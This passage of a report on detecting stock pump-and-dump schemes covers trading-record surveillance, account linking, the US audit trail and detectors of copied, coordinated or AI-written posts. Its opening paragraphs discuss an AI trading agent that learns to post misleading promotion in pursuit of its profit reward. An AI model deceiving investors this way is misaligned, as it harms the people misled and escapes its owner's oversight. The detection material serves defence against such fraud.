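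The owner is still the obvious person to hold responsible, having chosen the reward, given the agent a social media account and kept the profits. An owner who noticed that the posts were misleading people and left the agent running would have trouble claiming innocence. An owner who never looked would be harder to hold liable under a test that requires purpose. The European rule on false signals may cover that owner, since it also applies to people who ought to have known that the information was false, and Byrd's published result makes the danger easier to foresee. But an enthusiastic post need not contain a false fact. The closest human equivalent may be scalping, which involves a hidden plan to sell, though it is debatable whether an agent's learned pattern of buying, praising and selling amounts to such a plan.

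Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to change their approach, because they have relied on evidence of communication or intent that algorithms need not produce. One alternative is to impose duties that apply regardless of what the algorithm's owner intended. Wang and Saxena give two existing examples in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. An SEC rule requires brokers with market access to block orders above preset limits, and a European rule requires algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These controls limit the damage from an agent's trades, but they would not stop it from posting. LexBlog notes that it is also unsettled whether a firm that supplies the software connecting an agent to the market counts as a broker.

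Any of these approaches would work better with good records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* finds that studies of trading agents rarely log which inputs each decision used and where they came from. Without these logs, investigators cannot easily tell whether a false post caused an agent to buy. If the agent also publishes posts, investigators would need records of those posts and of the reward its owner set. Otherwise, someone who deliberately built a manipulative agent could claim it learned the fraud by accident.

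## Signs of manipulation in trading and account records

A stock purchase leaves a record, even though investigators may never learn which post led a person or a program to make it. Exchanges log every order and trade. Brokers know who opened each account, where its money came from and which shares it received. Market surveillance means monitoring these records and related information for signs of abuse.

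### From order data to an alert

A surveillance system takes in orders, cancellations, trades and background facts such as the size of each company's float. It estimates what is normal for each stock or account from recent history, then scores new activity by how far it departs from that. A score above a set threshold produces an alert for a stock, account or period. An analyst then checks for an innocent explanation, such as company news. If there isn't one, the analyst examines who was trading.

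An exchange can run several such systems on the same data. The Korea Exchange, South Korea's stock exchange, has used a broad "dragnet" that flags many cases for detailed analysis. Asia Business Daily's *From Experience to System... Korea Exchange Launches New Market Surveillance System* describes a narrower system, added later, that extracts the most suspicious transactions each day using criteria based on the law.

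Software also helps analysts review alerts. Nasdaq sells its surveillance software to other exchanges, and its generative AI tool gathers a company's filings, related news and an analysis of the news's tone for each alert, according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq Enhances Global Market Surveillance with GenAI*. This should save analysts a lot of searching, but it could also mislead them, because a forged announcement would appear among the news as an innocent explanation for the price jump. An analyst who believed the announcement could close the alert by mistake.

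### Scores for volume and returns

The standard score for an unusual day is

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the day's volume or return, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation over a recent window of days. A common threshold is a score of 3. If daily volumes followed a bell curve, a score above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 trading days. A stock that averages a million shares a day, with a standard deviation of 200,000, would have to trade more than 1.6 million shares in a day to exceed the threshold.

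The same formula behaves badly in a thin stock. These examples use a 20-day window.

| Volume over the last 20 days | Volume today | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 shares on four days, none on the other 16 | 3,000 | 4.8 |
| 100 shares on one day, none on the other 19 | 100 | 4.2 |
| None | 100 | Undefined, because s is zero |
| As in the first row, but with 50,000 shares on one of the empty days | 30,000 | 2.4 |

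The score can flag an ordinary investor and miss the second day of a pump. In the first row, one person spending $3,000 on a $1 stock is enough to trigger an alert. In the second, two identical small purchases within a month are enough, and the score would be 4.2 whatever their size. In the last row, the volume of 30,000 shares is six times the stock's total over the first row's 20 days, but the score stays below the threshold because the earlier burst raised both the mean and the standard deviation.

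An exchange can set a minimum size, ignoring days on which only a tiny part of the float changed hands. Renault, who scored bursts of tweets in a similar way, also required at least 20 tweets from 20 users. A minimum works better here than the common statistical method for handling extreme values, which replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. Both are zero for any stock that goes untraded on more than half the days.

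Exchanges can also score how often a stock trades separately from how much of it trades. If a stock normally trades on one day in five, and the days are independent, the chance that it trades on every day of a given five-day run is about 1 in 3,000. Genuine news can also cause such a run, but a single order from one investor cannot.

A return calculated from last traded prices can be large even when nobody has changed their mind about the company. If the best bid is 95 cents and the best offer is $1.05, a sale at the bid followed by a purchase at the offer raises the last traded price by more than 10%.

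Short windows also miss slow manipulation. Suppose a stock's daily returns normally average zero with a standard deviation of 3%, and fraudsters push the price up by 1% a day. The first day's score is only 0.33, and later scores fall as the higher returns enter the window. After 100 days, the price has risen by 170%. The returns for those 100 days add up to 100 percentage points, and the standard deviation for an ordinary 100 days is 30, so the score for the whole period is 3.3. The Korea Exchange added medium- and long-term criteria after a large manipulation case in April 2023, as Asia Business Daily's *Korea Exchange Establishes New Criteria for Long-Term Investment Warning Designation* reports.

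Brokers, which must also monitor their customers' trading, often get these settings wrong. FINRA's annual oversight report (2025) describes firms whose thresholds were too low or too high to identify meaningful activity, or didn't suit the type of security. Some firms did not look for patterns over several days or across customers, and others reviewed their alerts late.

### Who holds the shares, who sells and who buys

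Unusual trading volume and returns can come from honest enthusiasm. The identity of the buyers and sellers is better evidence of a pump-and-dump, because the fraudsters need to own a lot of the stock before promoting it and then sell it to other people.

FINRA describes two ways that shares end up in a few hands before a suspected scheme. In the first, nominee accounts invest in a small company's initial public offering, which helps the company reach the market. They later "funnel" their shares by selling them in a coordinated way to one or more foreign omnibus accounts, which pool the holdings of many clients. In the second, well after the offering, the company privately sells a large number of new shares to selected foreign investors without adequate public disclosure. Prosecutors describe a share issue of this kind in the Ostin case.

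When a few sellers funnel shares to one buyer through the market, an exchange can see them repeatedly trading with that buyer. A private sale happens off the market, so its first trace in the US brokerage system may be a large deposit of one small company's shares into an account, often a recently opened one. Founders, employees and early investors make such deposits too, so the broker needs to know more about the customer. FINRA advises brokers to look for customers referred by the issuer, especially if the same executive keeps appearing at different issuers, and for money moving between the issuer and the customer. Investments well beyond a customer's stated wealth are another warning sign.

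The victims' orders can also form a pattern. Members who follow a chat group's instructions on price send limit orders, which state the most the buyer will pay. Suppose 300 members each follow an instruction to buy 500 shares at $4.10 at 10:30. Within minutes, bids for 150,000 shares at a single price arrive from small accounts at many brokers, and most of these accounts have never traded the stock. Investors reacting to a headline would probably choose more varied prices and amounts, and many would pay the asking price. FINRA thinks these coordinated orders are likely what raises the price.

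Meanwhile, accounts that FINRA presumes foreign fraudsters control are often selling. A surveillance system can look for this by separating accounts that held the stock before the price rose from those buying it for the first time. For example, six earlier holders might sell 300,000 of the 400,000 shares traded in a day, while 700 first-time buyers buy 350,000. That looks much more like a dump than a day on which hundreds of earlier holders each sell a little, though the two days could look identical on a chart of price and volume.

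Each of these signs has an innocent counterpart.

| Sign | Record that shows it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A few accounts hold most of the float | Brokers' records of holdings | A fund has a long-term stake |
| A new account deposits a large block | The broker's deposit records | An early investor wants to sell |
| Accounts trade in step | Order records that identify accounts | They follow the same news or adviser |
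| Many limit orders arrive at one price | The exchange's order book | The price is a round number or a well-known target |
| Older holders sell to newcomers | Trades matched to accounts | Investors take profits after good news |

A combination of signs is stronger evidence than one sign alone because each has a different innocent explanation. For example, an early investor's wish to sell does not explain why hundreds of strangers bid the same price on the same morning.

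FINRA reports a new trend in which criminals break into customers' brokerage accounts, sell the investments there and use the money to buy the stock they are pumping. Monitoring posts would miss these purchases because they don't depend on a message to investors, but the broker can see a login from an unfamiliar device or place, followed by the sale of a varied portfolio to buy one microcap. A customer deceived by a chat group might make the same trades, so the login is the better clue to whether someone has hijacked the account.

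FINRA has also seen several suspected schemes involving the same company, so a stock's history is useful for detection. All these signs come from suspected schemes, and FINRA does not report how many it saw or how often each sign appeared in innocent trading.

### Linking accounts to the same people

Fraudsters can make their holdings look less concentrated by spreading them over nominee accounts. One common measure of concentration is

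H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is account i's share of the float. If one account holds 75%, that holding contributes 0.56 to H. If 20 accounts hold 3.75% each, they contribute only 0.028 in total, although the same person may control them all. An investigator who establishes that the 20 accounts belong together gets the higher figure back.

Shared details are the easiest links to find. FINRA recommends checking whether each application shares an email address, telephone number or physical address with other applications or existing accounts. When a broker finds one fraudulent application, it should also look for similar accounts opened at around the same time. The people who control suspected nominee accounts typically fund them and sometimes operate them remotely, so a shared source of funds or login location can connect accounts that have nothing else in common.

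An analyst can treat the accounts as points on a diagram and draw a line between any two that share a detail. Groups of connected points are candidates for common control. But some details are far more informative than others, and one simple weighting reflects this:

w = log₁₀(N / n)

An exchange can weight a detail that accounts share by log₁₀(N/n), where N is the total number of accounts and n is the number with that detail. Among a million accounts, a telephone number that appears on two has a weight of 5.7, while an internet address that a mobile network assigns to 20,000 customers has a weight of 1.7. Without weighting, an exchange could wrongly group hundreds of unrelated clients into a ring because they share an accountant's office address.

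The timing of trades can link accounts that share no details. If two accounts each trade a stock on 10 days out of 250, and choose the days independently, they will coincide on 0.4 days on average. The chance that they coincide on eight or more is less than one in 100 billion. But real investors react to the same news, so their trading days are not independent, and the analyst has to check how many other accounts traded on the same days.

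In a pump, the victims also trade at about the same time, because the organizers tell them when to buy. Timing alone therefore doesn't reliably distinguish victims from fraudsters, but funding and trade direction can help. Victims buy with their own money from many different banks, while nominee accounts with a common source of funds sell to them. AI trading agents could also cause innocent customers who don't know one another to trade together. If hundreds of them use agents built on the same language model, the agents may react to a post within the same few minutes.

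The Korea Exchange used to monitor accounts without being able to tell which ones belonged to the same investor. Since October 28, 2025, it has been able to link each investor's accounts automatically using pseudonymized national registration numbers, in which a code replaces the real number. The Financial Services Commission's *Government Approves Capital Market Rule Changes to Strengthen Response* (2025) estimates that monitoring investors instead of accounts will cut the number of surveillance targets by about 39%.

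That should save analysts time, but it isn't a 39% cut in false alarms. It also does little to expose nominee accounts, because each is in a different person's name and so has a different registration number. Funding, logins and timing are better evidence for identifying nominee accounts.

### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

A US exchange sees the orders on its own market and usually knows which broker sent each one, but not which customer placed it. Someone who buys through three brokers on four exchanges can look like many small investors. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database that lets regulators link that person's trades.

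The SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2012, and the exchanges and FINRA reported that it was fully working in July 2024. It covers both exchange-listed and over-the-counter shares. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the trail records when an order originates, where brokers send it, and every later change, cancellation and trade. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion such events.

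Each customer gets a code that regulators with a specific purpose can use to follow that customer's trading across brokers, accounts and markets. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into an interim value, and a separate part of the system converts that value into the code. The database never receives the original number.

The audit trail no longer has to hold customers' names or addresses, after a change that the SEC approved in January 2026. To find out who is behind a customer code, regulators can ask the broker or use an older system, electronic blue sheets, which supplies names and addresses but covers only completed trades. The audit trail shows limit orders that never traded, but investigators have to ask the broker who placed them.

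The audit trail is too slow to stop a fast pump. Fitbit's price peaked 11 minutes after the false takeover filing, but brokers report each day's activity by the next morning, regulators get the unprocessed data by the morning after that, and the corrected and linked version arrives on the sixth day after the trade. The delay matters much less in a longer scheme. The four accounts itemized in the Ostin indictment began selling more than six weeks before the peak, so linked records of their first sales would have been available about five weeks before the crash.

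Cost could make the system less useful. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $56 million a year to run, but the 2026 budget is $156 million. The exchanges and FINRA have sought comment on dropping the customer codes to save money, but have not formally proposed it. The New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that its exchanges need the codes to meet their regulatory duties. Without the codes, investigators would have to ask each broker separately to link accounts, which would weaken the system's most useful feature for finding a pump-and-dump.

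In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system and funding it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would send it substantially the same trade data. Firms would also have to keep most of the clocks that record their trading within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, making it easier to put orders from different markets in sequence. The SEC is accepting comments until January 25, 2027.

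### Machine learning on trading data

A detection rule flags a pattern that someone has already described. Machine learning can combine many weak signs, or learn what normal trading looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. The second approach is attractive because there are few confirmed cases of manipulation to train on.

One such method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary, then tries to rebuild the original from it. Researchers train it on ordinary trading, so it rebuilds ordinary days well and unusual days badly. The rebuilding error serves as the suspicion score. The literature review in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes an autoencoder for the Thai stock market, designed to handle sequences of data. It detected pump-and-dumps better than a method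 in which one network generates artificial trading data and another learns to tell it from real data.

Both methods depend on clean training data. If the "ordinary" days include undetected pumps, the network learns to reconstruct those well too. A large reconstruction error shows only that the trading was unusual, as it also is around an honest takeover.

Zaman, Ohi and colleagues (2026), in *A Clustering-Based Framework for Identifying Suspicious Trading Patterns in Capital Market*, grouped similar trades together, then used rules of thumb about market practice to label the suspicious ones. Their method flagged 2.02% of trades. Of those, it labelled 51.10% as spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, and 0.10% as pump-and-dumps, and it could not classify 46.83%. At these rates, an exchange that checked a million trades would have about 20,200 flagged, including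 about 20 labelled as pump-and-dumps and nearly 9,500 unclassified. The labels come from the rules, not from court findings, so these percentages do not measure how many real schemes the method would catch.

Single trades are also a poor basis for detecting a pump, because each purchase can look normal and the pattern appears only across many accounts over days or weeks. Outside researchers can rarely see this pattern because records of who traded are confidential, so some study cryptocurrency instead. *Detecting Crypto Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (2025), for example, tests ways of finding anomalies in noisy crypto prices without labelled cases.

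Researchers can also simulate the missing account records. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) describes a generator of artificial trades by an orchestrator, recruited helpers and victims. The orchestrator first buys gradually, then buys aggressively alongside the helpers as the price climbs steeply. The orchestrator then sells to the victims while the price collapses. Each simulated event lasts from a few hours to two weeks.

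Because the researchers know which accounts took part in the artificial schemes, they can measure exactly how many a detector finds. But the results apply to real markets only if real schemes resemble the artificial ones. The alleged Ostin scheme differs in that its promotion lasted more than two months and the itemized accounts made most of their sales while the price was still rising. A detector trained only on the artificial data could look for the selling too late.

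### The Nasdaq–Saudi pilot and systems in use

The most prominent recent test on a real stock market is an eight-month pilot by Nasdaq and Saudi Arabia's Capital Market Authority. The software looked for periods of unusual activity associated with a predefined set of behaviours. Nasdaq (2025) says in the headline material of its announcement that the authority "achieved 80% pump-and-dump detection accuracy", but in the text it says that the pilot identified 80% of the schemes in a historical sample "compared to traditional detection methods".

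The text describes a detection rate, the share of real schemes that a method flags. Accuracy is a different measure, the share of all cases, guilty and innocent, that the method classifies correctly. Suppose a sample contains 50 schemes and 950 innocent periods, and the software flags 40 of the schemes. Its detection rate is 80% however many innocent periods it flags. If it flags none of them, its accuracy is 99%. If it flags half, its accuracy is 51.5%, and analysts have 475 false alarms to review. Nasdaq says that its new tools reduce false positives but gives no false-alarm rate for the pilot. That rate is especially important because real schemes are rare.

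Nasdaq does not give the sample size either. If the software caught 8 of 10 schemes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If it caught 80 of 100, the range would be 71% to 87%.

The phrase "compared to traditional detection methods" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the sample consisted of schemes that older methods had already found. In that case, the 80% would measure how often the new software agreed with the old methods, and would not account for schemes that both had missed. The announcement also leaves out whether the software flagged the schemes before the price collapsed. The pilot is encouraging evidence that the software can recognize past pump-and-dumps in real data, but an exchange could not use it to estimate how many alerts to expect or how many losses they would prevent.

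Nasdaq planned to offer the new features from the last quarter of 2025 to all customers of its surveillance platform, which then included 50 exchanges and 20 regulators. The prediction market Kalshi, where people trade contracts on future events, adopted the platform in 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Adopts Nasdaq Surveillance Platform Already Used by the CFTC*.

On February 3, 2026, South Korea's stock exchange, the Korea Exchange, began using an AI system that gives each stock a score. Its developers trained it on online posts, reported spam texts, YouTube videos and price movements of stocks that the authorities had previously identified as possible targets (Financial Services Commission, *AI-driven Stock Market Monitoring System Adopted to Boost Early Response Capacity*, 2026). When a stock gets a high score, the authorities check for suspicious trading in it and investigate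 further if necessary.

In July the chairman of Korea's Financial Services Commission said the authorities would expand the use of AI surveillance (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Chairman presides over meeting on prevention of stock market manipulation*, 2026). A month later, another Korean regulator introduced an AI system for cryptocurrency markets (Faridi, *South Korea Deploys AI Enabled System To Detect Crypto Market Manipulation*, 2026). None of these announcements includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

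### What AI-written text leaves visible and what offshore accounts hide

AI-written messages do not hide the signs of manipulation in trading records. To take $10 million out of a stock at an average price of $5, the organizers must sell two million shares to other investors. If AI makes a promotion more persuasive, these signs may even become stronger, because more newcomers will buy from the same few sellers.

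AI may affect account records more than trading records. FINRA warns that fraudsters use generative AI to produce fake identity documents and deepfake selfies, which can defeat brokers' checks when someone opens an account online. If false identities become easier to produce, manipulators could use more nominee accounts, with smaller holdings in each. FINRA's warning covers identity theft generally and doesn't give the number of accounts in suspected pump-and-dumps that were opened this way. Money still has to reach each account, so funding records may become more useful if identity documents become less reliable.

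A lone scalper with one account and a large following leaves far fewer traces, because the fraud needs no nominee accounts or large deposit. In the trading records, the scalper may look like any investor who bought early and took a profit. Detecting the deception requires comparing the trades with what the scalper was telling followers at the time.

Offshore pooled accounts make it harder to identify who is trading. When a foreign broker trades through an omnibus account at a US firm, the US firm's records may show only the foreign broker as its customer. Those records could look the same whether one fraudster holds 75% of the float or 5,000 unrelated savers hold that share between them. The audit trail doesn't solve this. Even foreign customers who trade in their own names can be hard to follow, because a person who gives different government identity documents to different brokers may receive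 several customer codes, as the SEC acknowledges.

A US broker can still see that the pooled account has accumulated much of one small company's float, perhaps from a group of accounts that all sold to it, and that it sells heavily as the price rises. The broker can then ask the foreign institution who owns the shares. US brokers must investigate suspicious activity in such accounts, but FINRA found that some had no reasonable procedures for doing so and others had not properly assessed the foreign institutions they dealt with.

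## Signs of manipulation in the wording, timing and authorship of messages

Trading records can show that a few accounts sold to hundreds of newcomers, but not what the newcomers had read. Exchanges can look for that in messages, some of which appear before the first unusual trade. Australia's regulator, ASIC, already combines trade data with surveillance of X, WhatsApp, Reddit, Discord and the stock forum HotCopper, according to its *Pump and dump scammers put regulators on high alert* (2025). Software can search messages for copied wording, accounts that act together, the vocabulary of past pumps, or signs that a machine wrote the text. It can also check whether a message's claim is true, regardless of its style.

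### Copied and reworded posts

Renault could recognize his 255 fake accounts because they reused the same sentences. To search for copies automatically, software turns each post into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. A common weighting, called TF-IDF, is

weight = (times the word appears in the post) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of posts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every post gets a weight of zero, and a rare word gets a high one. The software then compares two posts, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

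cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the posts share no weighted words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

Here are three posts about an invented company:

- A: "Zorvex wins huge battery contract, buy before Friday"
- B: "Zorvex wins huge battery contract, buy before Monday"
- C: "Big energy storage deal for Zorvex, get in this week"

Every word has a weight of 1 here to keep the arithmetic simple. A and B have eight words each and share seven, so their similarity is 7/8, or 0.88. A and C share only the company's name, so their similarity is 1/√(8 × 10), or 0.11. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would match A with B but not with C, although all three make the same claim.

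Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, turns these comparisons into a daily score for each stock, which is one part of a combined risk score. The software takes up to 200 posts that mention the stock and calculates the share of all pairs with a similarity above 0.8. If 20 of 200 posts are copies of one another, they account for only 190 of the 19,900 pairs, or about 1%. If a stock has only three posts that day and two match, the score is 33%. An exchange would therefore need a threshold that depends on the number of posts. Neela used artificial social media data, so the published results do not show how well the score works on real posts.

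Comparing posts by meaning can catch some of the reworded ones. A neural network trained on large amounts of text converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The cosine formula then works as before. A good embedding model would probably place A and C close together, but it would also place both close to an honest post by an investor who had read the same news and wrote that Zorvex had signed a large storage order.

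*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026), the most informative recent test of these methods, used political messages rather than stock promotion. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East. They then added campaigns written by a language model to the dataset, without posting anything on Telegram. The campaigns spread invented stories through 5, 10 or 20 channels, which also published ordinary posts as cover. Because the researchers knew which channels belonged to each campaign, they could measure what each method caught.

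The reported measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The older methods worked only on campaigns that had the particular trait those methods test for.

| Method | AUC when the campaign had the trait | AUC when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
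| Posting at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No better than guessing |

Comparing weighted words gave intermediate results. On reworded campaigns, this method scored 0.86–0.93 when the posts named a distinctive organization and 0.74–0.80 when the claims were vague. Comparing meaning detected every campaign that posted often, with an AUC of 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

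The quieter campaigns were much harder to find. Comparing the meaning of messages still gave an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, but on average no more than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones. If all 195 ordinary channels were active, an analyst would have had to rule out about 32 of them to find eight campaign channels.

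Many of these false alarms were channels that relay the same news sources. Stock forums have similar accounts, which repost press releases and price alerts. Dozens of them may publish the same message within minutes of a genuine announcement, so an exchange cannot treat a cluster of matching posts as evidence of fraud without knowing where the news came from. However, posts promoting a stock have to identify it somehow, and an obscure company's name should make them easier to find, as distinctive names did for the reworded political campaigns.

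Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote nearly all the ordinary posts too, and every method failed. The simulated channels reacted to the same news in much the same language, and their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. Real investors who use language models have different interests and give the models different instructions, so their posts should be more varied than the simulated ones. But if more of them let a model write their posts, comparisons of meaning will probably produce more false alarms.

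In the simulation, some ordinary channels also restated a campaign's invented stories in their own words, and the software wrongly flagged many of them as members of the campaign. An investor who sincerely repeats a promoter's claim could look guilty for the same reason.

### Accounts that act together

Software checks for coordination by comparing accounts rather than single messages. For each pair, it counts how often the two accounts post the same link within an hour of each other, post in the same two-minute period, or publish matching text. A group of accounts with many such matches may be under common control.

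Raw counts mostly pick out busy accounts, because two large news channels will inevitably publish many similar posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore divide the number of matches by the accounts' output:

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts by each account. If two news accounts publish 400 posts each and have 20 matching pairs, w is 0.05. If two small accounts publish 14 posts each and have four matching pairs, w is 0.29. The value is higher for the small accounts because matches make up a much larger share of their posts.

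The best-known study of this kind in the stock market, *Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018), predates modern language models. The researchers collected about nine million tweets from May to September 2017 that contained cashtags, which are ticker symbols preceded by a dollar sign. They found 1,926 peaks, defined as hours in which the number of tweets about a stock exceeded its average by more than ten standard deviations.

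Retweets made up 60% of the tweets in these peaks, compared with 23% of all stock tweets. Many of the peak tweets listed a few famous companies alongside many tiny ones, mostly over-the-counter stocks. The companies usually had no business in common. Among the over-the-counter stocks, smaller companies tended to be mentioned more in the peaks. Cresci and colleagues concluded that someone was attaching obscure stocks to popular tickers so that people searching for Apple or Amazon would come across them.

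Cresci and colleagues then examined the 25,957 accounts that had posted or retweeted in the 100 largest peaks. Their software encoded each account's history as a string of letters, one per action, and looked for accounts with suspiciously similar strings. It classified 18,509 accounts, or 71%, as bots (accounts run by software). Twitter later suspended 9,490 of the 25,957 accounts, including, by the researchers' figures, 48% of those classified as bots and 8% of the others. This suggests that the software had found a real difference.

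This is strong evidence of automated promotion but weaker evidence of fraud. Twitter could suspend an account for reasons unrelated to stocks, and Cresci and colleagues did not test whether the tweets moved prices or whether anyone behind the bots sold shares. Some bots are legitimate, such as those that post every new company filing.

The list of stocks that an account promotes may be the most useful part of its history, because rewording a post does not change the list. If two accounts each picked ten stocks independently and at random from 5,000 microcaps, the chance of sharing three or more would be less than one in a million. Some overlap is normal because accounts react to the same news, so an analyst should give more weight to stocks that both accounts mentioned before any news or price move that would explain their interest.

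*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to recognize accounts run by a language model. It combines an account's profile, its posts and the order of its actions. It records each action as an original post, a repost or a reply, then compresses the record with ordinary file compression software. A repetitive record shrinks more than a varied one, so the compressed size is a simple measure of how mechanical the account's behaviour is. The full system classified 98.46% of accounts correctly in one public dataset and 97.50% in another.

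Those figures probably overstate how well the system would do on a stock forum. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests of bot detectors often give inflated results because they compare bots with randomly chosen people. Most people post rarely, so a detector can do well just by flagging busy accounts. The survey recommends comparing bots with honest users who post just as often, and penny-stock forums have many such users. It also notes that detectors often fail when the bots' invented personalities change.

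*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which coordinated accounts adjusted their timing and language to resemble genuine communities. It proposes using changes in an account's behaviour as evidence of manipulation. An account that wrote about football for six years and now writes only about one microcap is worth investigating, but the change alone doesn't show whether its owner sold it, lost it to a hacker or took up investing.

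### Classifiers trained on pump messages

A classifier learns from messages that people or rules have already labelled, so its quality depends on whether those labels are right. It scores each new message by how closely the wording resembles that of past pumps. It doesn't need to find copies of the message or a second account posting it, so in principle it could flag the first post of a campaign.

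The main study of stock forums shows how difficult the labelling is. For *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums* (2023, published in *Digital Finance* in 2025), Nam and Skillicorn collected 18,555 posts and 312,578 comments from two penny-stock forums on Reddit between October 2019 and June 2020. They had no list of proven frauds, so they inferred the labels from the market. They counted a post as part of a pump if the stock's price and volume then rose more than two standard deviations above their averages for the previous five days, and the price later fell sharply. They also replaced each company's name with its industry so that the classifier could not memorize which stocks had risen.

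Their best overall classifier, a neural network trained on both posts and comments, gave these results for the posts:

| | Labelled as a pump | Not labelled as a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,304 | 2,068 |
| Not flagged | 702 | 13,481 |

The program flagged 76.7% of the posts labelled as pumps and 13.3% of the other posts. Of the posts it flagged, 52.7% carried the pump label. Its accuracy was 85%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 84%, because only 16% of the posts were labelled as pumps.

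The figures measure how well wording predicts a rise and fall in price, not how well it identifies fraud. One post in six was labelled a pump, far more than the number of real schemes is likely to justify. Several of the classifier's mistakes listed by Nam and Skillicorn look like faults in the labels. In one post, a user asked why a healthcare stock had shot up for no apparent reason. The post was labelled a pump because of the price pattern, so the classifier's sensible decision not to flag it counted as a missed pump. The classifier also flagged a post saying that a stock was "about to soar", which counted as a false alarm, but didn't flag one predicting a rise "to the moon", which counted as a missed pump.

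Nam and Skillicorn also left out the steepest half of the price rises because they considered genuine news more likely to have caused them. This may have removed the fastest pumps along with some legitimate rises. Posting rose sharply over the study period, which ended in the first months of the pandemic, and the classifier learned to treat the names of popular industries as signs of a pump. An exchange would have to retrain it regularly, preferably on cases that a court or regulator had confirmed.

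Classifiers do much better on messages from cryptocurrency groups that organize pumps openly. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *PumpSense*, manually reviewed 283,017 messages from 39 such groups on Telegram and found 2,246 announcements that a pump was starting. A second person relabelled a sample of 5,000 messages, and the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly. The classifiers' input was each message together with the five before it and the five after it.

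| Classifier | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Time per window of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, which counts words and combines simple rules | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9.4 microseconds |
| BGE-M3, a neural language model | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 50 milliseconds |

F1 combines precision P and detection rate D in one number, 2PD/(P + D), which is high only if both are high. The simpler classifier did nearly as well as the neural one because the announcements were easy to recognize. For example, the phrase "minutes left" appeared in 40.5% of the windows with an announcement and 2% of the others. The main test slightly overstates live performance, since an exchange could not read the five later messages until the group had sent them.

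*Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Bolz, Patsias and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that sorted messages into six types: announcements of a coming pump, countdowns, the naming of the coin, results, delays and everything else. The system's average F1 was 0.982. GPT-4o produced the original labels, which people then checked and sometimes corrected, so the score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o.

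Bolz and colleagues also tried to predict the target from trading data before the organizers named it. Twenty seconds before the pump, their system ranked the right coin among the top five of 51 in 24 of 43 events, compared with about four expected from guessing. A minute before the pump, its success rate was 19%. An exchange could learn from the messages that a pump was coming, but the target remained uncertain until just before the buying began.

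LightGBM's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the windows without an announcement, while Nam and Skillicorn's classifier wrongly flagged 13.3% of ordinary posts. The tests used different data and labels, but the main reason for the gap is probably the purpose of the messages. Members of an open pump group know they are taking part in a pump and hope to sell before the others. The organizers have no reason to hide the pump from members and need thousands of them to buy at the same moment, so they announce a time, count down and give a clear instruction, all of which a classifier can detect.

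Someone promoting a stock to victims needs the message to pass for honest advice, so they write about contracts, earnings and undervalued shares, as sincere investors do. In the Ostin case, private groups allegedly received daily instructions to buy. A classifier might easily recognize such instructions, but an exchange would first need access to the groups. Public advertisements are easier to obtain but contain less evidence.

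### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. Many rely on the fact that language models generate text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. GLTR, an older detector, checks how high each word ranks among a model's predictions for that point in the text. People choose unlikely words more often, so a passage made up almost entirely of top-ranked words is suspicious. Short posts contain few words to check, and careful editing can change the result.

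Antonakaki and Ioannidis recently trained a simple classifier on short sequences of letters to distinguish real channel posts from AI-written simulations of the same channels' posts. It reached an AUC of 0.96 in both English and Russian. If the scores of real and AI-written posts followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with this AUC would miss about 20% of AI-written posts when set to wrongly flag 5% of human posts, and about 44% when set to wrongly flag 1%.

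Even this result may be optimistic for a stock forum. All the simulated posts came from one language model, and the classifier was trained on that model's writing. Some of its success also came from differences in subject. The same kind of classifier still scored 0.66 when distinguishing real spring posts from real summer posts, although people presumably wrote nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that detectors make mistakes and miss some AI-written text, so their system uses two detectors and treats the scores only as supporting evidence.

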